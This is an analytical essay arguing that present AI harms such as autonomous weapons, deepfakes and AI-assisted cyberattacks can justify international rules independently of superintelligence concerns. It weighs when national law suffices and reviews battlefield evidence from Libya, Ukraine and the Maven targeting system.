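# Autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the case for international AI rules that does not depend on superintelligence

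## What is the argument, and what does it leave out?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules and institutions that states share for managing the technology, from binding treaties to voluntary declarations. People who want more of it usually give one of two reasons, or both. Some fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and want rules in place before anyone builds it. Others point to harm that AI systems already in use cause or make easier, such as weapons that pick their own targets and fake sexual images of real people. The case from present harm has three premises and a conclusion:

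1. AI systems in use now cause or enable serious harm.
2. States acting alone cannot deal with some of that harm.
3. International rules could reduce that part of the harm at acceptable cost.
4. So such rules are justified now.

The list doesn't mention superintelligence, so people can accept every line whether they think it is a fantasy or expect it within two years. They may still disagree about how much the conclusion matters, since those who expect superintelligence soon may think the resulting rules are worth having but nowhere near enough.

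The conclusion also depends on a moral assumption missing from the list, that states should adopt shared rules when those rules would reduce serious harm with acceptable drawbacks and separate action would not. Few governments openly reject this, but one that puts its freedom of action first might consider the drawbacks of almost any binding commitment unacceptable.

A more practical difficulty is that all three premises have to be true of the same harm. An advocate could show serious harm with evidence about fake sexual images, show the need for joint action by pointing to foreign propaganda, and show that rules work by citing nuclear treaties. Each claim might be true, but the conclusion would not follow for any of the three. So the advocate has to make the case for each harm separately, and needs a test for when national law can't deal with a harm.

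The "acceptable cost" in the third premise includes diplomats' time as well as money. Someone convinced that superintelligence will cause a catastrophe within a few years may think a year of talks on fake videos is wasted, and would then reject the premise even though it does not mention superintelligence. So although the argument is worded neutrally, its appeal is only mostly independent of what people believe about superintelligence.

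The word "could" in the third premise also matters. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), a Financial Times column that The Irish Times ran under that title in June 2026, lists autonomous weapons, deepfakes and scams among the dangers of AI and proposes a disarmament treaty between the United States and China. The columnist expected the attempt to fail. That forecast is compatible with the third premise if the premise is about what rules would do once states adopted and obeyed them. The premise then supports the modest conclusion that states should try.

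### Who has argued this way

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defence, summarized the argument in a 2024 column that the Oman Observer published as *Artificial intelligence and national security*. Nye noted that estimates for the arrival of machines much smarter than humans ranged from a few years to a few decades, but he set that question aside and wrote that "the growing risks from today's narrow AI already demand greater attention." Narrow AI handles a limited range of tasks, unlike a system that can do nearly anything a person can.

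The rest of the column only partly makes the case that these dangers need international rules as well as attention. Nye recalled that countries agreed on a nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1968, which now has 191 members, and that international inspectors regularly check their civilian energy programmes. In 1978, during the Cold War, the leading nuclear powers also agreed to restrain exports of the most sensitive equipment and knowledge. Nye thought these precedents suggested "some paths for AI", though he granted that the technologies have obvious differences. But he also reported little optimism about AI arms control at that summer's meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of former officials, academics, businesspeople and journalists whose discussions the column summarised. His list of dangers also included a possible future harm that he called among the most frightening, terrorists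 using AI to develop a contagious virus.

Other writers considered both existential and near-term risks. Project Syndicate's 2024 collection *The Real AI Risks*, which included Nye, called an AI apocalypse "not impossible" in its summary but insisted that governments address more immediate risks to security and democracy. In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, the foreign-policy specialist Heather Ashby counted deepfakes and biased facial recognition among the near-term risks and wanted the United Nations to address near-term and existential risks together. Ashby rejected the idea that limited resources force a choice, but the essay does not show that there would be enough resources for both.

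The most prominent official version comes from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. At a Security Council debate in September 2025 he called AI "no longer a distant horizon", according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. He also renewed his call for a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, as CADE noted in *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. States had not begun negotiating one when he addressed the Council again on 24 November 2026. In that speech, reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he named three risks to peace: AI on the battlefield, where algorithms increasingly shape which targets are selected; AI-driven falsehoods, which he blamed for polarisation and lost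 trust; and an uncontrolled commercial and geopolitical race. He again urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

Xinhua's account of Guterres's November speech does not mention superintelligence. Two months earlier, however, he had listed "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats facing the world, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The November speech is good evidence that a politician can make the case from present dangers without mentioning superintelligence, but not that Guterres considers those dangers the whole case.

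Scientific bodies have supplied evidence for the argument's premises without drawing its conclusion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, reported in July 2026 that child sexual abuse imagery made with AI and sexual violence using deepfakes have become more common online, with women and children suffering most. The Panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China holds 15%. The lack of expertise gives some support to the premise about states acting alone, because a government that cannot inspect a system will struggle to enforce a law about it. But the Panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The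 International AI Safety Report, another expert review, also describes growing evidence of real-world harm but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to a summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026* (2026).

### Weapons, targeting aids and deepfakes

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. Nye's Oman Observer column describes a case in Ukraine, where Russian forces jam Ukrainian signals, so the Ukrainians program their devices to make the final decision about when to fire. Missile defences raise a similar issue, because a person may have no time to intervene.

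Most proposals for new rules therefore focus on human control, meaning how much human judgment and ability to intervene a rule requires in an attack. States dispute the exact wording. Nye proposed that people should be "on the loop", tightly defining in code what a weapon may do. A person "in the loop" would take part in each decision to fire.

An AI targeting aid is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human, who decides whether to attack. For example, the US military's Maven Smart System picks out possible targets in satellite and drone imagery for analysts and commanders. A targeting aid is not itself an autonomous weapon, but the difference can become small. An officer who approves each suggestion within seconds still makes the decision but may add very little judgment to it.

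This distinction matters because the rule an advocate proposes may not cover the harm the advocate describes. What Guterres told the Council about "AI-enabled targeting" applies to targeting aids at least as much as to autonomous weapons. But he asked for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, and a treaty limited to those would not cover software that advises a human commander.

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that appears to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. In January 2024, for example, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Political deepfakes attract much of the news coverage, but Ashby points out that most deepfakes are pornographic images of women who never consented to them. Such images are usually called non-consensual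 intimate imagery, a term that also covers real sexual or nude photographs made or shared without the subject's consent.

The definition of a deepfake excludes two related problems. One is false news stories written by chatbots, so the "falsehoods" in Guterres's speech are a much broader category than deepfakes. The other is synthetic images of child abuse that depict no real child, though many countries' laws on abuse material may cover them.

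### Forms of international governance

A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it. Nye's model was the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. None deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though states have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular types of arms. By May 2026, 130 states had expressed support for a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). In November, a push by around 100 countries to negotiate one failed in Geneva, as Global Issues reported in *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

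International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already covers autonomous weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use.

Voluntary declarations create no legal duties. One example is the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which came out of a summit in Barbados in November 2026. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

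Technical standards work through companies and their customers. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published by two international standards bodies in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Police cooperation needs no new AI rules where existing criminal law is enough. In February 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, supported a Danish-led operation involving 19 countries against people who shared AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

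Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, expect AI governance to consist of several institutions with different memberships, some new and most adapted from existing ones. If they are right, "international rules" in the third premise could mean anything from a declaration to a treaty with inspections. A declaration is easy to sign but may reduce no harm. A treaty with inspections might reduce a good deal of harm, but states would have to spend money on it and give up some secrecy. We can't judge the premise until its advocate says which form the rules would take.

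### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are loose labels

Writers commonly call present harms "near-term" and superintelligence "long-term". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020), showed that these terms cause much confusion, because some authors use them for when a problem arises and others for how advanced the AI behind it is. One guide it cites defines "near-term" by date and "long-term" by technology.

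This confusion has led to misunderstandings. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon.

Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with four dimensions, each a spectrum. *Capabilities* concerns whether the AI exists today or is much more advanced. *Impacts* concerns whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future. *Certainty* runs from well-understood problems to speculative ones, and *extremity* concerns whether someone considers harms of every size or prioritizes the largest. The paper lists autonomous weapons among the standard examples of near-term issues, but it doesn't place them or deepfakes on all four scales, which would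 show differences that the near-term label obscures.

Autonomous weapons and deepfakes need little or no AI capability beyond what exists today, though better AI would make both more potent. The Ukrainian devices were in use by 2024, and Ashby found that a simple web search turned up many sites offering to make deepfakes.

The impacts are more mixed, with some immediate and others lasting. A strike kills at once, and a fake sexual image harms the person it depicts as soon as it spreads. But Guterres also warned that military AI is within reach of non-state armed groups, and know-how that has spread that far is hard to take back. Deepfakes also slowly damage trust. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a "gradual erosion of information integrity" as persuasive and misleading content becomes easier to produce. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect such lasting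 effects of existing technology when they divide everything into near-term and long-term issues.

The strength of the evidence varies within each case. There is strong evidence that people use deepfakes for sexual abuse, but damage to public trust is harder to measure and even harder to attribute to deepfakes. It is easier to establish that armies use autonomous weapons than to find out whether these weapons kill more civilians than human-operated ones would have in the same fight, because battles rarely allow that comparison. The risk of a war starting because two sides' machines react to each other is more speculative still.

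The two cases differ most in how extreme the harm can be. Deepfakes can ruin a person's life and harm a great many people separately, but people don't usually worry that they will cause a single catastrophe. The harm from autonomous weapons ranges from one mistaken strike to large-scale killing. Military AI can do even greater harm without superintelligence. Guterres called the possible integration of AI into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe". Near-term harms can therefore be large, and some of them are uncertain.

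The least confusing way to separate near-term harm from long-term risk is by the capability of the AI involved. Near-term harm is harm that AI systems already in use cause or make easier, even if its effects last a long time. Long-term risk is the possibility of catastrophe, including loss of human control, from AI much more capable than today's, even if that AI arrives soon.

Evidence about autonomous weapons and deepfakes can support rules on each, but it cannot justify a proposal like *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, because of the danger of human extinction. The harm done by fake images, however great, has no bearing on whether that danger is real. It is a separate question whether present harms support measures that fall between these two, such as the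 common baselines for the most advanced AI systems that Guterres also requested in November 2026.

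## When does a harm need international rules rather than national law?

A government can usually reduce a harm if someone within its reach could prevent it, even if someone else caused it. A country that imports dangerous toys can't close the foreign factory, but it can stop the containers at the port and fine the shops. So an AI harm doesn't need international rules just because the culprit is abroad. Advocates of such rules have to show either that nobody within the government's reach can stop the harm, or that the government won't act unless others do too.

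A harm may need international rules rather than national law for four common reasons. The harm may cross borders, states may be competing with each other, offenders may be able to move to the country with the weakest laws, or one state may be harming another state's people. These reasons overlap, but they call for different rules.

### Harm that crosses borders

When a company releases a harmful tool and most of the victims live abroad, its government bears much of the burden of regulating it but gets little of the benefit. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda for scholars of international politics, attributes the growth of global AI initiatives to these externalities and to the spread of AI development across several countries. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that states can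 control an externality effectively only if they coordinate regulation as far as it extends.

A harm that crosses borders does not always seem to need international rules. Importing countries control many foreign products through ports and shops, and the European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) also provides some evidence for this. It compared nine areas of AI policy and found the benefits of international governance lower or mixed for data privacy, although personal data crosses borders constantly.

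Borders cause more trouble when a victim wants a remedy. A woman who finds herself in a fake sexual video may have to pursue an anonymous uploader in one country, a website in another and a software maker in a third. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that cross-border damage is inherent in AI supply chains, so liability rules that stop at the border will work less and less well. It looks for models in other fields, including the liability rules for commercial nuclear power, though that comparison is limited because a nuclear plant has a known owner and a fixed location. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the more modest point that disputes over jurisdiction and applicable law already complicate data privacy regulation. This is compatible with the finding of Dennis and colleagues, because such disputes can make national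 law harder to apply without making it useless.

### States that compete

Sometimes a government could act but has a reason not to. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI with the nuclear race, in which being ahead brought large benefits, and warns that similar pressure may lead states to overlook safety. A two-state game shows how this works. Each state either restrains itself or deploys a new weapon. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each state, with state A's first.

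| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, are each deciding whether to deploy an autonomous weapon. If A expects B to hold back, A gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by deploying. If A expects B to deploy, it gets 1 by holding back and 2 by deploying. A does better by deploying in either case, and so does B, so both deploy and get 2 when both could have had 3. National law can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a state that bans the weapon at home while its rival deploys only lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1.

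A bare promise doesn't help either, since each state still gains by breaking it. An agreement can work if each side can check on the other and will deploy in response to a breach. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *p*, soon enough that it ends up with 2, while a state that cheats undetected gets 4. Cheating on a state that complies is then worth 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p* on average. Complying is worth 3, so it is better than cheating when *p* is above one half. If inspectors catch 80% of cheats, cheating is worth 2.4, but if they catch 30%, it is worth 3.4 and the agreement fails. Autonomous weapons are hard to inspect because a software update may turn a drone that a person steers into one that picks its own targets, without changing what an inspector sees.

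The payoffs are assumptions, and small changes to them matter a lot. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, argues that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, which endanger their owners as well as their enemies, rather than that it will fall behind. Suppose that danger cuts the payoff for deploying alone from 4 to 2.5. Each state then does best to do whatever its rival does, and it does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. States would then mainly need reassurance, and visits or shared test results might achieve a good deal without penalties.

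But a state that expects to win the race might get 3.5 when both deploy, and would then gain nothing from an agreement that gives it 3. Competition makes international rules both more necessary and harder to get. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* notes that rivalry limits cooperation because states fear unfair outcomes or violence. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that states have an incentive to remove any barrier that might cost them power, and proposes workers' collective action as a supplement to governance.

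The game also includes payoffs only for the two governments, so it leaves out civilians in a third country where one of them uses the weapon.

### Offenders who can move

In *AI regulation*, the legal scholar Filippo Lancieri describes a simple model in which a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then either adapt to the rules or evade them by exploiting differences between jurisdictions. Finally, the government must choose between tolerating some evasion and switching to rules that apply across jurisdictions.

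National bans may remove few abusive websites if operators can move them abroad. Imagine 200 such sites spread evenly over ten countries, nine of which ban them. If the sites couldn't move, 180 would close, a fall of 90%. Now suppose that a typical site makes $50,000 profit a year and that moving costs $10,000. After one year, an operator who moves is $40,000 better off than one who closes. If ten of the 180 sites earn too little in a year to cover the move and shut down, and the other 170 go to the tenth country, that country now hosts 190 sites and the total has fallen by only 5%.

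The tenth country also now has more reason to stay lax. If each site spends $2,000 a year on local hosting, annual hosting revenue from these sites has grown from $40,000 to $380,000, while most of the victims live elsewhere.

Before the tenth country signs a treaty, the other nine could still reduce the number of sites by ordering banks and search engines to stop serving them, wherever they are hosted. If that cut a typical site's profit to $8,000 a year, an operator who looks one year ahead wouldn't spend $10,000 on moving. That would leave only the roughly 20 sites that were already in the tenth country. An operator who looks two years ahead would expect $16,000 and move anyway, so the nine would have to keep up the pressure. It would take evidence about offshore operators to know whether real sites behave like this. The arithmetic shows only that a ban on hosting is weak by itself, and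 that rules aimed at customers and payments can achieve some of what a treaty would.

National law can address biased hiring software. Even if the vendor moves its headquarters abroad, British law can still hold an employer responsible for how it hires staff in Leeds.

### One state harming another's people

If the offender is a foreign government, the victims' state can't arrest it and usually can't sue it either, because international law generally gives states immunity from each other's courts. Italian courts allowed claims against Germany for war crimes that its forces committed between 1943 and 1945. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity, even though nobody disputed that the crimes were serious. National courts are therefore a poor place to decide what another country's army may do with an autonomous weapon.

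States also harm each other's people in peacetime. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and could link about 75% of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. These figures cover all kinds of cyberattack and don't separate out those that involved AI.

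This reason supports international law, but not necessarily a new AI rule. Advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons still have to say what the treaty would add to international humanitarian law.

### Six harms compared

All four reasons apply most clearly to AI-assisted cyberattacks, though the official evidence from autumn 2026 is worrying but imprecise. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September but gave no count, as Alexander Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Artex, the most prominent of these tools, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.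 The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Japan has figures for data breaches, though not for AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, reports that the country's Personal Information Protection Commission received 2,094 breach reports between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Of the 2,094, 830 came in the first 16 days of October. September had 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. The total of 260 million people affected, roughly twice Japan's population, counts many of them more than once, but it leaves out breaches at financial and telecommunications firms.

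Nippon.com's staff write that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, but this is not an official finding. Several reports can also stem from one attack, because companies file the reports and an attack on a shared cloud service can hit many of them. In November, an attack on KARTE, an information distribution service, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The article also cites a private survey that counted 237 breach cases in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services to businesses. The survey and the Commission may count differently, so the survey's lower number doesn't show that the surge had ended. Together, the British and Japanese evidence makes a recent rise in AI-assisted attacks very likely, but its size is still unclear.

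The table applies the four reasons to this harm and five others. Its entries are judgments, and better evidence could change some of them.

| Harm | Crosses borders? | Do states compete? | Can offenders move? | Does one state harm another's people? | How far can national law go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Sometimes, if the vendor is foreign | Slightly | The vendor can, the employer can't | No | Most of the way |
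| Job loss | Partly, through trade | Somewhat: no state wants to slow its own firms | Some firms can move work abroad | Not normally | Most of the way, through taxes, benefits and training |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Far on prevention, not on catching foreign attackers |
| Sexual deepfakes | Often | Hardly | Websites can, local offenders mostly can't | Rarely | Far against local offenders, less far against foreign sites |
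| Election deepfakes | Sometimes | Somewhat, where states run influence campaigns | Yes, if they work online | Sometimes | Far against domestic campaigns, not against foreign states |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, in most wars | Yes | Makers and exporters sometimes can | Yes, in wars between states | Only as far as a state's own forces and exports |

Biased hiring software has the weakest case for international rules. The employer is subject to national law, the applicant usually lives in the same country, and a government that bans discrimination protects its own people whatever other countries do. Dennis and colleagues also found lower or mixed benefits from internationalising work on bias.

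Job loss is less clear-cut. If only one country taxed automation, it might lose business to its neighbours, which is an argument for coordination. More than 130 countries accepted a similar argument in 2021, when they agreed on a minimum corporate tax. But governments don't need other countries' consent to provide retraining and unemployment benefits, which are most of what they can offer someone who has lost a job to AI.

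Sexual and political deepfakes both include cases that national law can handle and cases that it may not reach. Police can deal with a man who makes sexual images of a neighbour, but the site that sold him the tool may be abroad. A US regulator fined the American political consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, but it could not have fined a foreign intelligence service in the same way. Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits in internationalising content provenance, meaning records of where an image or recording came from and whether anyone has altered it. Such records are more useful if phones, editing software and social networks in different countries can all read them. That supports a shared technical standard, which is much narrower than a treaty banning deepfakes.

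Cyberattacks complicate the test because they satisfy all four conditions, yet many of the best remedies are domestic. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). It could do this without other countries' agreement. Catching the attackers would still require international police work, and restraining governments would require agreements between states. The NCSC expects China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028.

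National law can do much less about autonomous weapons. A state can control its own army and its arms exports, but it can't legislate for an opposing army. How much harm these weapons have done in battle is a separate question that affects whether they should be regulated at all.

### Should present harms stay with existing bodies?

Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its organisers deliberately left several present harms off the agenda. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the meeting mainly to the most capable general-purpose models and to the risks of loss of control and of misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The organisers said they were not minimising misinformation, bias or mass automation, but considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes that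 are underway" and by each country's domestic processes.

The narrow scope was reasonable for a two-day meeting of about 100 people. The organisers wanted to complement rather than repeat work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and elsewhere. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the US think tank CSIS, also attributes the narrow scope to the dialogues that already existed. More generally, officials who have worked on discrimination or election law for years probably understand those problems better than members of a new AI forum would, and a forum that covers every harm may settle none of them.

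Only part of the objection contradicts the premise, though. If domestic law is enough, states can deal with the harm alone. But if existing international processes are enough, states still need to cooperate, and the dispute is over whether they need a new forum.

The summit's organisers were right that national law can deal with biased hiring software, and mostly right about job loss. They were right about election deepfakes when a domestic campaign is responsible, but wrong when a foreign state is. Sexual deepfakes were not on their list. National law can deal with local offenders and with platforms that do business in the country, but not with a site that can profitably move abroad. The organisers never claimed that national law was enough for cyberattacks, and they included AI-assisted attacks in the summit's scope. These attacks were largely a worry about future models in 2023. Three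 years later they are a present harm, and dealing with them still requires international cooperation for the same reasons.

National law is not enough to control autonomous weapons, because one country's law will not restrain another's army. But states already have a forum for negotiating rules on these weapons, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Someone could reasonably want them to finish the work there before starting elsewhere, though years of talks have yet to produce a binding instrument.

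*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a different argument for relying on national law. It argues that international institutions are weakening, that there is currently no path to an ambitious global arrangement, and that the United States should therefore focus on domestic governance. The paper is about the most advanced AI, not deepfakes or weapons. Even if it is right about the prospects for a global arrangement, that doesn't show that national law can deal with the harm, since a treaty may be both necessary and unobtainable. The paper also makes the useful point that opportunities for cooperation may be brief, and that a country with working domestic rules is better placed to use them. That seems particularly true of sexual deepfakes, where governments can learn from each other's laws before they try to harmonise them.

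### What international rules cost

According to the International AI Safety Report, international coordination limits sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules, and can involve long negotiations between countries with different priorities. If ten countries try ten laws on deepfakes, they may discover which one works, whereas an early treaty could commit all ten to a bad one.

The slowness of treaty-making is a serious problem when the technology changes quickly. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months, not years. Treaty talks commonly take years, and governments then need more time to ratify what they agree. A treaty that names particular tools could be out of date before it takes effect. One that regulates conduct, such as attacking a hospital's computers,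 would last longer but leave more room for argument about what it covers.

Negotiators can also agree on a text so weak that it requires almost nothing of anyone. This is most likely when every state must agree, because the least willing state can threaten to block it. In the ten-country example, once 190 websites have gathered in the tenth country, its signature matters more than any other, so it can demand a loophole in return. Offenders' ability to move therefore strengthens the case for a universal rule but also gives the laxest country the most power to weaken it. The nine willing states might do better with a strict agreement among themselves and joint pressure on payments.

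A central AI organisation might ease some of these problems and worsen others. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, studied the history of other international regimes and found both advantages and disadvantages in centralising. The choice can differ by harm, since a police network for sexual deepfakes and a weapons treaty would need different members and expertise.

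Repressive governments can misuse international rules. A treaty against "false content" might help an autocrat demand a satirist's identity from a foreign platform. Human-rights groups raised a similar objection to the UN cybercrime convention that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, because it requires states to help each other gather electronic evidence of serious crimes, and governments differ over what should be a crime. Careful drafting can reduce this danger. A rule against sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent is much less useful to a censor than a rule against political falsehood, which is one reason to treat sexual and election deepfakes separately. States can also reserve the right to refuse requests that target political speech, although a government sheltering real offenders could use that right as an excuse to refuse.

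## What have autonomous weapons and AI targeting done in war so far?

An attack on a single target usually has five steps. The attackers find an object, such as a truck on a road, and identify it, perhaps as an enemy fuel tanker. They select it from everything else they could hit, an officer approves the attack, and a weapon strikes. The attackers then try to assess the damage to decide whether to strike again.

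Machines have handled parts of targeting for decades, since radar finds aircraft and guided missiles steer themselves. More recently, software has taken over much of the work of identifying and selecting targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies which unit is best placed to attack a target and suggests a direction of attack and a munition. Since late 2024 it has incorporated Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, and commanders can have it list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

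People still take part in targeting, at least formally. Analysts review and validate the labels the AI puts on objects, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) notes that humans select all targets, in line with Pentagon policy. The table compares targeting aids like Maven with four kinds of weapon.

| System | Find | Identify | Select | Approve | Strike | Autonomous weapon? |
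|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person, by switching it on | Machine | Yes |
| Munition that hunts for radars | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person, at launch | Machine | Yes |
| Drone with AI guidance for the final approach | Person, sometimes with software | Person, sometimes with software | Person | Person | Machine | No |
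| Drone that searches an area for targets by itself | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person, at launch | Machine | Yes |
| Targeting aid such as Maven | Mostly machine | Machine proposes, person checks | Machine ranks, person chooses | Person | Any weapon | No |

The officer who launches an autonomous weapon also approves an attack, but before anyone knows exactly what it will hit. That approval in effect covers whatever fits the weapon's programming within a certain area and time.

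Defensive guns and missiles are the oldest autonomous weapons in regular use. US warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980, and in automatic mode it fires at incoming missiles too fast for a crew to react to. Few people object, because a missile diving at a ship is hard to mistake for anything else. But in 2003 US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the batteries' operating procedure was largely automatic and that their crews had learned to trust the software.

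A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, which armies have had since the 1990s, homes in on the signals of air-defence radars. Those radars are almost always military, so distinguishing military targets from civilian ones is fairly easy. This is much harder for a drone that hunts for trucks, because civilians drive trucks too.

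### Libya in 2020

The most famous case of an autonomous weapon in battle comes from two paragraphs by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. In 2020 the Tripoli government, backed by Turkey, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters came under attack from remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish drone. It added that the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

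The Panel established that Kargu-2s reached Libya, and it held Turkey responsible for supplying them. It also listed a Harpy among the weapons transferred to the government's side. But it gave no date, place or victim for any attack in which a machine chose the target, and the word "or" in its account allows for the possibility that piloted drones did all the killing. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise concluded that the Panel had not said for certain that autonomous weapons killed anyone.

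Some of the press coverage seems to be based on a misreading of the Panel's text. According to a news article in the ICRC's online casebook on the law of war, Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones and autonomous weapons. In the Panel's text, that phrase comes straight after a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to them. The head of STM, the manufacturer, also said in 2021 that the Kargu-2 could not pick and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though a manufacturer under international scrutiny has an obvious reason to say so. Still, the public evidence doesn't show that the drone ever attacked anyone on its own, although it does show that the drone was in Libya.

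### Ukraine and Russia

Both armies in Ukraine use huge numbers of small attack drones, which pilots steer using video from onboard cameras. Jamming often cuts the video in the last few hundred metres. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link still works, and software keeps the drone pointed at it until impact.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, a pilot flying by hand needs six or seven drones per hit, and a pilot with AI guidance needs one or two. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and pilots may save the better drones for particular kinds of target. A hit rate also measures only whether the drone reached the target the pilot marked. If the pilot marked an ambulance, the software would make the drone more likely to hit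 it, and the hit would count as a success.

AI-guided drones were still a small share of Ukraine's drones in 2024. Ukraine ordered about 10,000 of them, equal to about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones it made that year. In 2025 the US-German company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 more guidance kits by the end of the year.

Reporting from 2026 covers what the drones do better than it covers how many there are. In an article whose headline translates as "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator", the Radio Svoboda journalist Мартищенко quotes someone enthusing that the AI can see a target a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it at all. If so, software is helping to find targets as well as reach them. A more cautious September article from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), describes AI helping drones and missiles to navigate, recognise targets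 and correct their course under jamming, but notes that it cannot yet fully replace an operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, also treats full autonomy as a goal the two sides are racing towards.

Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense, because a person chose the target. The same is true of the Ukrainian devices Nye described if a pilot marked the target first.

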